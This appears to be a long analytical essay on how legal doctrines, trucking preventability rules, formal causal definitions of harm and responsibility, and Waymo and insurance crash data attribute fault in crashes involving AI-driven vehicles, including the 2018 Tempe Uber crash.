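The barge owner in *Carroll Towing* had not started the danger. A tug's crew mishandled some mooring lines, and the barge broke loose, hit a tanker, sprang a leak and sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak in time for nearby tugs to pump out the water. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

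### When someone else started the danger

Courts once denied any recovery to plaintiffs whose own carelessness contributed to their injuries. This rule, called contributory negligence, goes back to the English case *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). Alabama and Maryland are among the few states that have kept it.

The doctrine of last clear chance softened the rule that plaintiffs recover nothing if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a road with its front feet tied together, and a wagon ran it over. He recovered the donkey's value despite his carelessness because the wagon driver could still have avoided the animal. Under the later US version, a defendant who carelessly missed the last opportunity to prevent the harm was fully liable.

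The details depended on the plaintiff's position. If the plaintiff was helpless, it was usually enough that the defendant should have noticed the danger. If the plaintiff was merely inattentive, the defendant usually had to have actually seen them. To apply that distinction to an AI-driven car, a court would have to decide what counts as seeing. The car's logs might show that its sensors detected a person several seconds before its software recognised any danger.

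Most states now use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. In "pure" comparative fault states, such as California, plaintiffs recover the percentage of their damages that was not their own fault. "Modified" states do the same but award nothing to plaintiffs whose share of the fault reaches 50% in some states or exceeds 50% in others. Courts that adopted comparative fault generally dropped last clear chance as a separate rule, so a missed opportunity to avoid the crash now affects the percentages instead.

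Suppose a pedestrian carelessly walks in front of an AI-driven car at night. The car detects her in time to stop but brakes late and injures her. Her losses are $1 million, and a jury would assign 60% of the fault to her and 40% to the car's operator.

| Rule | She receives | Implied attribution factor |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | 0 |
| Contributory negligence with last clear chance | $1 million | 1 |
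| Pure comparative fault | $400,000 | 0.4 |
| Modified comparative fault | $0 | 0 |

The same crash can therefore have an attribution factor anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on where it happened. Small differences of opinion about fault can also change the award. If the jury split the fault equally, she would receive $500,000 in a modified state that bars only plaintiffs who are more than half at fault, and nothing in one that also bars those who are exactly half at fault.

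The shares also need not add up to the whole harm. Under contributory negligence without last clear chance, the operator would also recover nothing if it sued the pedestrian for damage to its car, because it too was careless. An analyst who treated a failed claim as proof that the defendant was blameless would find nobody at fault for the crash. The jury's percentages, where they exist, are much more informative than the award.

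### Germany's "ideal driver"

German traffic law starts from the danger of operating a vehicle rather than fault. Section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act* (juris' English translation) requires a vehicle's holder, roughly whoever keeps it, to pay for death, injury or damage that occurs during its operation, unless force majeure caused the accident. When several vehicles contribute to a crash, section 17 divides the loss between their holders according to the circumstances, especially how far each of them caused it.

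Section 17(3) releases a holder entirely if the crash was an "unavoidable event". Both the holder and the driver must have taken all the care the circumstances required, and the event must not result from a defect in the vehicle or a malfunction of its equipment. A software failure in an AI-driven car would presumably rule out the release even if the holder and driver had taken that care.

The courts introduced the ideal driver as a reference for interpreting section 17(3) of the Act, which does not mention one. The Federal Court of Justice explained how this reference works in a December 2024 judgment, published by Haufe. In that case, a driver had moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped refuse truck. An oncoming car braked hard, and the motorcyclist behind it also braked, fell and was badly injured. His motorcycle had no anti-lock brakes, and it hit neither car.

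The court held that the crash was not unavoidable for the motorcyclist. Reacting perfectly once the danger exists is not enough, because an ideal driver might never have got into that position. Someone who knew his motorcycle could slide under hard braking would have left enough distance to stop in a controlled way. The court reached this conclusion without deciding whether the motorcyclist had breached any duty of care.

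The driver who passed the truck could also be liable, even though her car touched nothing, because her manoeuvre had influenced the motorcyclist's braking. If a Waymo car had made the same manoeuvre, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave out the crash because nothing touched the Waymo car.

A driver who was not shown to be at fault may still have to bear a substantial share of the loss if the accident might have been avoidable. In an earlier Bundesgerichtshof judgment, *BGHZ 20, 259* (1956), a motorcyclist hit a vehicle that had turned sharply across his path. Nobody proved that he was at fault. But he may have been going only 20 mph, and a driver of "abnormally scrupulous care" might have braked or swerved in time, so he bore a third of his own loss. The court added that a driver's share could fall to nothing if the other party had been reckless and the danger posed by the driver's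 own vehicle had contributed little.

Germany recommends a maximum of 130 km/h on motorways, but many stretches have no legal limit. In a judgment reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, a driver travelling at 160 km/h or more hit a car that had changed lanes seconds after joining the motorway. Exceeding the recommended speed was not a fault in itself, and the court could not disprove her account that she had braked at once. She and her co-defendant still had to pay 25% of the damage to the other car, because she could easily have avoided the crash at 130 km/h.

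The Deutscher Anwaltverein, an association of German lawyers, describes a similar case that an appeal court in Koblenz decided in 2013. A driver doing about 200 km/h bore 40% of the loss, although the other driver had moved straight from the entry lane into the overtaking lane. At 130 km/h, moderate braking would have prevented the crash. The two cases show courts assigning intermediate shares to responders, the parties who had to react to a danger somebody else created, but two cases cannot establish a scale.

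This standard also counts uncertain cases against a driver who exceeded 130 km/h. The driver has to show that the crash would still have happened at 130 km/h, with comparably severe results. A fault filter usually does the opposite and leaves out any crash in which fault is unproven.

Section 17(3) does not release the holder from liability when a vehicle hits a pedestrian, according to a court summary in Gesetze Bayern's *Halterhaftung bei Unfall mit dementem Fußgänger* (2021). The holder has to pay, less a reduction under section 9 for any fault of the pedestrian. In that case no reduction was possible, because the pedestrian had severe dementia and was not legally responsible for his or her actions. A metric based on German liability would therefore assign more liability to vehicles that hit pedestrians than to vehicles that hit cars, even if both crashes were equally hard to avoid.

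### "Preventable" crashes in US trucking

US truck regulation has two definitions of a preventable crash. One is in eCFR's *Definitions and acronyms*, the definitions section of the federal rules on truck companies' safety ratings, which calls an accident preventable if it "could have been averted but for an act, or failure to act" by the company or driver. Read literally, that is close to a plain but-for test. It doesn't compare the driver with a reference driver or require the crash to be foreseeable, so it could cover a crash in which a car hits a truck from behind at a red light, since the truck would have been elsewhere if it had left the depot later.

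The Crash Preventability Determination Program, which decides whether a crash counts in the FMCSA measure of truck companies, uses a narrower standard. It compares the truck driver to one with "normal judgment and foresight", which is a much less demanding test than the German ideal driver. The standard also excludes the waiting truck, because a driver who has stopped properly usually cannot safely avoid a car coming from behind.

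FMCSA departs from that standard by also classifying a crash as preventable if the driver or company was prohibited from operating the truck at the time, for example because of a licence violation. If a car runs into the back of a properly stopped truck whose driver has no valid licence, the crash is therefore "preventable", although a licence would not have stopped the car. This is the reverse of the Sugar Notch decision. The rule may encourage companies to check licences, but it makes preventability a worse measure of driving.

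FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program Quarterly Statistics* (2026) gives the results up to 26 June 2026:

| Determination | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not preventable | 71,446 | 95.9% |
| Preventable | 1,245 | 1.7% |
| Undecided | 1,822 | 2.4% |
| Total | 74,513 | 100% |

These figures come from a selected set of crashes, so they do not show that truck companies and drivers could have prevented only 2% of their crashes. A review starts only if the company, its driver or their representative asks for one, and they have little reason to submit a crash that the driver caused. Most of the 21 eligible crash types also describe someone else's error or an outside event. Crashes in which another motorist hit the truck from behind make up 39% of all determinations. By contrast, reviewers in the agency's 2015 study assigned the critical role to the truck or bus, or its driver,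 in about 36% of cases. That study used a different question and a different sample, but the gap shows how much the results depend on who chooses the cases.

The results vary more when it is harder to tell from the crash type whether a crash was preventable. Reviewers found that 91% of the crashes that became eligible only because a video showed what happened were not preventable. For crashes involving a non-motorist, such as a pedestrian, the share was 84%, though reviewers had decided only 121 of these.

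Fleets with more than 500 trucks or buses received a "not preventable" finding in 97% of their determinations, compared with 92% for fleets of five or fewer. One company submitted 2,039 requests. The larger fleets may drive more safely, choose their cases more carefully or have better evidence, but the totals don't show which.

During FMCSA's 2023 consultation, an association of independent truck drivers asked the agency to review crashes on its own initiative. The agency refused in December 2024, partly because it has no direct access to police reports. Reviewing every crash, or a random sample, would remove most of the selection problem. An AI operator with full sensor records of all its crashes could do this far more easily than a truck regulator.

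The program's reviews take 90 days on average, according to FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program (CPDP)*, which is fast by legal standards. But unlike at a trial, people injured in the crash do not take part as an opposing side.

### Why verdicts make poor data

Most injury claims settle without a verdict. In December 2017, a motorcyclist collided with a Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was testing in San Francisco. The car had started to change lanes and then moved back. Marchant and Bazzi write that the police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but he sued, and General Motors settled on undisclosed terms within six months. An analyst could code Cruise's share of the fault as 0 based on the police report, or as something higher based on the settlement. Neither number would reflect a court's finding, and the company may have paid mainly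 to avoid publicity or an unpredictable jury.

Cases that reach trial are not typical. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that parties tend to settle when the outcome is clear and go to trial when it is close. If both sides have similar stakes and information, plaintiffs will win about half of trials, whatever the legal standard or the defendant's overall conduct. Real win rates often differ from half, partly because stakes are unequal. A company that operates a fleet of vehicles may fear a precedent and settle its weakest cases, so its trial record would make its driving look safer than it is.

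Unequal resources also affect the earlier stages. A person with a minor injury may not find a lawyer willing to take the case, while an operator has engineers, experts and all the data. The record of lawsuits therefore underrepresents small harms and people who cannot afford to pursue a claim.

Verdicts also arrive late. A company can replace its driving software many times before a case ends, so the finding may describe a system that no longer exists.

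Juries may also apply different standards to AI systems and people. Marchant and Bazzi expect jurors to be particularly harsh towards automated vehicles, and punitive damages to be larger and more frequent. They also argue that better sensors give plaintiffs more opportunities to claim that the vehicle should have avoided a crash it did not cause. Manufacturers' total liability could then rise even while automation reduces crashes, in which case a metric based on liability would wrongly indicate that safety had worsened. Marchant and Bazzi made these predictions before robotaxis were widespread, without a large set of verdicts to draw on.

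The amounts awarded are also a poor measure of severity. Section 12 of Germany's Road Traffic Act normally caps total compensation for deaths and injuries in one event at €5 million, but the cap is €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. Identical injuries could therefore lead to different payments, although the caps apply only to claims under that Act.

A trial produces evidence that opposing parties have tested. Each side can challenge the other's experts, and US courts can order a company to hand over internal records. In the German motorcycle case, the appeal court had set the other driver's share at 40%, partly because it thought the motorcycle would have hit the car in front if it had not slid past. The motorcyclist's lawyers showed that the expert had assumed a following distance of only six or seven metres without evidence for it. The Federal Court of Justice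 set the judgment aside and sent the case back.

The court in the motorway case was similarly careful with evidence. It accepted the expert's estimate that the cars' speeds had differed by about 43 km/h at impact, because he had derived it directly from the damage. It was more cautious about his estimate that the driver had been doing 178 km/h, because that depended on how quickly the other car had accelerated. An analyst can use findings like these to reconstruct a crash without adopting the court's division of fault.

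### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Marchant and Bazzi, the car's laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough for the car to stop. Drawing on the accident investigators' report, Ryan and colleagues explain that the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded the information about her path each time, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had deactivated an automatic braking system, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone.

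Ryan and colleagues separate four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the tasks attached to a job, causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, legal responsibility means liability to pay or be punished, and moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Their analysis of the crash compares causal contributions with legal outcomes:

| Finding | Who was involved | Contributed to the crash | Legal outcome |
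|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention to the road | Safety driver | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of the safety driver | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Inadequate risk analysis | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Deactivated automatic braking | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor safety culture | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Crossing the road illegally | Pedestrian | Yes | None |
| Weak government oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |

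Seven factors contributed to the crash, but only one led to a legal finding. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, more than five years after the crash. Her plea did not establish that she caused the death, because endangerment is an offence of creating a serious risk.

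Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for an AI system's output. The safety driver had a duty to watch the road, so some of the blame was justified. But her inattention was a foreseeable result of asking someone to supervise a system that rarely needed help, and Uber had done little to check that she was paying attention.

Whether the crash was avoidable depends on which driver we use as the reference. Marchant and Bazzi think an ordinary human-driven car would probably have hit Herzberg too, because the road was dark. Tempe police concluded in June 2018 that the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the safety driver had been watching. The automated system had an even better chance of avoiding the crash, because its sensors worked in the dark.

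A fault filter that relied on court findings against Uber would give this death an attribution factor of 0. A metric based on what the car's sensors made possible would give it 1. Koopman's equal split would also give it 1, because only one vehicle was involved.

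## Formal definitions of harm and shares of responsibility

Many incidents never lead to a legal finding of fault. An analyst who needs an attribution factor for every incident can instead calculate one from a model of how the incident happened. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for this, which often give different results. All of them depend on what the analyst thinks the system could or should have done instead.

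### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations that link them. A simple model of a red-light crash needs three variables, each equal to 0 or 1:

- *R* is 1 if another car runs the red light. Its value comes from outside the model.
- *B* is 1 if the AI-driven car brakes in time. Suppose a software flaw makes the car ignore cross traffic, so *B* = 0.
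- *C* is 1 if the cars collide, which happens if the other car runs the light and the AI-driven car does not brake: *C* = *R* × (1 − *B*).

If *R* is 1, the equations give *C* = 1, a collision. To see what would have happened if the AI-driven car had braked, the analyst replaces the equation for *B* with *B* = 1, leaves everything else unchanged and solves again. *C* is now 0, so the failure to brake was a but-for cause. The same method shows that running the light was also a but-for cause.

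An analyst can't answer such questions from crash statistics alone, because the data never include the same crash with a different response. The equations have to come from physics, experiments or expert judgement. If the values of the outside variables are uncertain, the analyst can assign them probabilities, and the model then gives a probability for each outcome.

### Harm compared with a default action

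Under the counterfactual comparative account, which philosophers have discussed more than any other definition of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula:

$$h=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the situation and *y* the outcome. The analyst compares *a* with a default action *ā*, and *y*\* is an outcome the default might have produced. *U* is utility, a number for how well off the person is. Harm is the expected shortfall in utility compared with the default.

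Suppose the default is to brake, and utility is 1 if nobody is hurt in the red-light crash and 0 if someone is. The harm is 1 if braking would certainly have prevented the injury, and 0.4 if braking had a 40% chance of preventing it.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. In their model, three independent traits determine whether a patient would recover untreated, respond to treatment 1 and be allergic to treatment 2. With no treatment as the default, the results are:

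| Treatment | Recover | Recover only because of treatment | Die only because of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The recovery rates are equal, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility, so a net figure does not show how much harm was offset by benefit. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with a benchmark rate has the same limitation. If human drivers would have caused 100 deaths and the fleet causes 50, the fleet might have prevented 50 of those deaths and caused no new ones, or prevented 70 and caused 20 new ones.

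Researchers disagree about whether that difference should matter. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) reviews a debate in medicine in which Dawid and Senn defend judging a treatment by its average effect alone, while Mueller and Pearl want to give harm extra weight. Any extra weight on harm would make treatment 1 better than treatment 2. Treatment 2 would be better than no treatment unless each death it caused counted for more than four lives saved.

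Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action would cause less harm and have at least as high an expected utility. Their main result concerns AI systems that choose actions using only a score for actions, situations and outcomes. They prove under mild conditions that, for any such score, some change in circumstances can make the system's best-scoring choice strictly harmful, even if the system retrains on new data.

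For example, a developer could make a system prefer treatment 1 by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. Suppose the disease then changes so that both treatments still cure 80%, but treatment 1 kills people who would have recovered and treatment 2 does not. The system would keep choosing treatment 1. A score that subtracts counterfactual harm directly avoids this problem, but calculating it requires a causal model.

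This proof shows that a harmful change exists, but not how often one would occur in practice. There is some evidence, though, that ignoring harm can lead to worse decisions. Richens and colleagues used trial data to build a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. In that model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

Measuring counterfactual harm is difficult because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial of either treatment would show that half of untreated patients recover and a fifth of treated patients die. Those who died might all have died anyway, or might all have recovered, so the treatment could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 20% of the patients who received it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, find a similar limit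 on using an AI system's behaviour to infer how much harm its internal model predicts. Behaviour can narrow the range but generally can't identify a single value. Robotaxi logs are more informative, because an analyst can simulate the same crash with a different response.

### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Measuring harm by comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened can give strange results when a second danger would have caused the same outcome. Suppose a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, but the car behind would have killed her a moment later if the robotaxi had stopped. She would have died either way, so by this measure the robotaxi did her no harm.

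Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this by requiring an actual cause rather than a but-for cause. An actual cause passes the but-for test when the analyst holds some other variables at their actual values. The second car did not actually hit the pedestrian. If the analyst holds that fixed and makes the robotaxi brake, the pedestrian survives, so the robotaxi caused her death.

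They also require the outcome to be worse than a default utility, roughly the level of wellbeing the person could expect. In Beckers and colleagues' numerical version, the harm is

$$h=\max\{0,\;\min(d,u')-u\}$$

where *u* is the person's actual utility, *d* is the default utility and *u′* is the utility in the alternative that the causal test uses. If several alternatives pass the test, the one with the largest harm counts.

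The two accounts differ on one of Beckers and colleagues' own examples. An automated car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, but the car would hit the vehicle in eight. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

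If the default action is to do nothing, counterfactual harm is zero, because Bob is better off than he would have been without the swerve. Under the causal account, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle. Bob would then have been unhurt without the swerve, so the harm is 0.5 if the default utility is 1.

That comparison imagines a car driving straight at a stopped vehicle without hitting it. Beckers and colleagues partly deal with this by defining "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not really have been worse. The swerve was harmful but not strictly harmful, so the manufacturer could argue that it was justified. Bob replies that he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the analyst adds that option to the model and believes him, the swerve becomes strictly harmful. Counterfactual harm would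 also rise to 0.5 if alerting Bob were the default.

Richens and colleagues give a counterexample to the causal account. An officer sees a soldier drowning but does not try to rescue him, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. When the analyst holds fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, the causal account implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded.

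Richens and colleagues handle the pedestrian's death by counting only the robotaxi's direct effect on her and ignoring its effect on the second car. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to count gives the analyst too much freedom. Richens and colleagues consider the direct and total effects answers to different questions. For a safety metric, the freedom to choose is a problem unless the analyst sets the rule before seeing the results.

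The accounts also disagree about the two treatments:

| Case | Counterfactual harm | Causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve into the fence | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0% of patients | 16% of patients |
| Treatment 2 | 10% of patients | 20% of patients |

Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and use a cure as the default. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, including the deaths of patients whom the disease would otherwise have killed. Treatment 1 never kills anyone, but 20% of its patients die, and 80% of those would have survived with treatment 2. They make up 16% of all patients given treatment 1.

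Treatment 1 therefore causes harm only because treatment 2 exists. Similarly, an AI system's harm score could rise when an operator gained access to a better system, even if the first system's behaviour stayed the same. Such a score might help someone choose between systems today, but its trends over time would be hard to interpret.

### Degree of responsibility

Both definitions measure harm, but neither divides responsibility among several causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a score from 0 to 1 for each cause:

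$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

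The same formula applies to crashes. Suppose two cars approach a crossing and neither brakes. If either had braked, the other would have passed safely. Each driver's failure was decisive, so each scores 1. Now suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, so close that they will crash unless both brake, and neither does. Each driver's failure would have been decisive only if the other had braked, so each scores 1/2.

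| Crash | What would have prevented it | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing | Either driver braking | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| In the narrow lane | Both drivers braking | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Pedestrian with a second car behind | Both cars braking | 1/2 for the robotaxi, 0 for the second car | 1/2 |

The second car in the last row scores 0 because it never hit anyone. The robotaxi would score 1 if the analyst allowed the unrealistic possibility that the second car kept going and still missed the pedestrian.

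These scores can't serve as shares of a total. Suppose cars from two fleets crash into each other 20 times, in ten crossing crashes and ten narrow-lane crashes, and each crash injures one person. Each fleet is assigned 10 × 1 + 10 × 1/2 = 15 injuries, for a total of 30, although only 20 people were hurt. Dividing each score by the sum for its crash corrects the total, but then every driver in these crashes scores 1/2, the same as under Koopman's equal split. An analyst could still use the original scores to compare a fleet with human drivers, provided they modelled the human crashes in the same way.

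In the Tempe crash, the scores for one death add up to at least 3. The evidence suggests that either an attentive safety driver or the car itself could have prevented the crash, so the driver's inattention and the car's failure to brake each score 1. The pedestrian's decision to cross also scores 1.

Another drawback is that a driver's score depends on how well other people behaved. If the other driver in the narrow lane had braked, the AI-driven car's failure would have been decisive and scored 1. The same mistake therefore adds half as much to a fleet's score when the other driver is also careless. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this conflicts with a standard principle of US injury law, under which a second wrongdoer does not reduce the responsibility of the first.

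The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides up events. If the other driver in the narrow lane had to both brake and steer, and the analyst models these as separate variables, the AI-driven car's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The score also doesn't reflect the size of a contribution. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a porch can hold 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. The porch collapses, and the two people receive equal scores.

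*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility. This supports it as a description of people's judgements, but a safety metric also needs totals that make sense. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

When the facts are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities and call the result the degree of blame. Suppose spraying a field with insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and he catches one. The chance that he would not have caught it without the spray is one in three, so the degree of blame is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, the sprayer's share of the loss is $100.

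This lets an analyst score crashes that investigators could not resolve. If there is a 70% chance that braking by either driver alone would have prevented the crash and a 30% chance that both had to brake, the AI-driven car's score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. The analyst still has to decide what knowledge to base the probabilities on. A doctor who did not know about a drug's side effects has no blame when judged by what they knew, but may have a great deal when judged by what they should have known. For an AI-driven car, the probabilities could come from what its software recognised before the crash, what its sensors should have allowed it to recognise, or what investigators learned afterwards.

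### Choosing the default

All these definitions compare what happened with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and an AI-driven car brakes late and seriously injures her. Her utility is 0.4, on a scale where 0 is death, 0.9 is a minor injury and 1 is no injury. These values are invented.

| Default action | Result of the default | Counterfactual harm |
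|---|---|---|
| Not braking | Death | 0 |
| Braking as late as the car did | Serious injury | 0 |
| Braking when an attentive driver would | Minor injury | 0.5 |
| Braking as soon as the sensors detected her | No injury | 0.6 |

In practice, a model of a reference driver can supply the default. That makes the comparison repeatable, but someone still has to decide how good the reference driver should be.

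Failures to act are the hardest cases because, if doing nothing is the default, a system that does nothing can never cause counterfactual harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a hospital could then avoid all harm by treating nobody. Doing nothing would also count as harmless in the NOHARM cases where it could lead to severe harm.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that different questions may need different defaults. They consider a patient who dies without treatment. If a doctor ignored guidelines that required treatment 1, the natural default is that treatment, which would have saved 60% of such patients, so the expected harm is 0.6. If a passing stranger with no duty of care did nothing, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is 0. Because the two cases differ only in duty, choosing a default still requires deciding what one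 party legally owed another, which can't be determined from the formula.

Beckers and colleagues imagine an AI system that detects brain tumours more accurately than doctors overall but misses one that a surgeon could have removed, and the patient dies. The family compares the result with what a doctor would probably have found, and under that default the patient was harmed. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the fair comparison is with other results that policy could have produced. Under that default, the patient was not harmed.

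Using a default utility instead of a default action does not remove the problem, because the choice of default can still change which option is less harmful. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures most patients but kills a few. If the default is full health, the drug is more harmful, because it usually leaves the patient worse off than surgery would have. If the default is the patient's current condition, the drug causes no harm, while surgery with a 5% risk of death causes an expected harm of 0.025.

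Degree of responsibility has no explicit default, but the analyst still has to list what each party could have done. If the model treats late braking as a fixed property of the car, the car's response can't be a cause and has a degree of responsibility of 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers which events are normal or typical. This can rule out far-fetched alternatives, but the analyst must judge what is normal.

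An analyst can limit these problems by choosing the default before examining the incidents, applying the same default to the benchmark, and reporting how the ranking changes under another reasonable default. These checks matter because the papers that propose the definitions do little to test them on real cases. Richens and colleagues use invented examples and drug-trial data, Beckers and colleagues use invented examples, and the 2025 paper by Bellot and colleagues relies on simple invented medical cases. None of these papers shows whether two analysts with the same incident report would build the same model, choose the same default and reach the same score.

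## Counting robotaxi crashes with and without fault

Some analysts of robotaxi safety count every crash, whoever caused it. Others use insurance claims as a sign of fault, or read the crash reports and judge fault themselves. Published figures rarely rely on a causal model or a court's finding. Waymo supplies most of the usable data, and its record looks good under all three common methods, but how good depends on how the analyst treats crashes that other people caused.

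### Every crash, whoever caused it

Waymo's headline reductions, 82% for injury crashes and 95% for those with a serious injury or death, ignore fault. They also hide large differences between types of crash. Waymo compares the injury crashes its cars had over 271.3 million miles with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
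|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. Other types of injury crash fell further, so front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's total but only a sixth of the benchmark's. Leaving front-to-rear crashes out of both totals would raise the overall reduction from 82% to 89%.

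Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were 82% below the benchmark, and crashes in which the Waymo's own airbag opened were 95% below it. In about five out of six of Waymo's airbag crashes, only another vehicle's airbag opened, compared with about one in three for human drivers. Other cars running into the back of Waymos would produce this pattern, since front airbags protect people in the striking car.

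Teoh and colleagues answered the question more directly by reading the crash narratives. Their IIHS study covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, with 64 crashes that they judged reportable or possibly reportable to the police. That rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

In front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles, the Waymo ran into the other car twice and the other car ran into the Waymo 13 times. Per mile, Waymos hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that figure runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

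Waymo and IIHS disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and about 76% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most and adjusts for unreported crashes. The IIHS benchmark covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, without that adjustment. Waymo's benchmark would still be about 4.6 if it weren't adjusted for unreported crashes.

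Neither source covers other operators' crash rates, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Insurance claims as a sign of fault

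Liability insurance pays for harm that the insured party does to others, so the number of claims is a rough measure of fault. Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, have published two studies of such claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the first, in which they divided the claims against Waymo by its mileage. For the benchmark, they divided the claims against privately owned cars in the same zip codes by those cars' estimated mileage.

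The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims. The 76% reduction in property damage claims is imprecise because these rates imply only about three claims, where human drivers would have had about twelve. The paper also warns that the estimate of human mileage may be inaccurate. This is a smaller concern, because the difference would disappear only if the private cars had travelled about four times as far as estimated.

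The second study covered more than 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. Against those cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the benchmark cars explains little of the result.

Waymo (2024) called this robust evidence that it "had no responsibility in the vast majority" of its collisions. The comparison with human drivers can't show that by itself. A fleet could have fewer claims per mile because it crashes less, because fewer of its crashes lead to claims, or both. To find how often Waymo was responsible, an analyst would have to divide the number of claims by the number of Waymo's collisions.

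Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of fault, because people can claim against a party who did nothing wrong, or not claim even when they have a good case. Koopman accepts that insurers may assign blame fairly consistently when two vehicles collide, but he is more worried about pedestrians and cyclists, who may have no insurer of their own. Human drivers can also settle a minor crash in cash to protect their premiums, which would lower the human benchmark and make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

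### Reading the reports one by one

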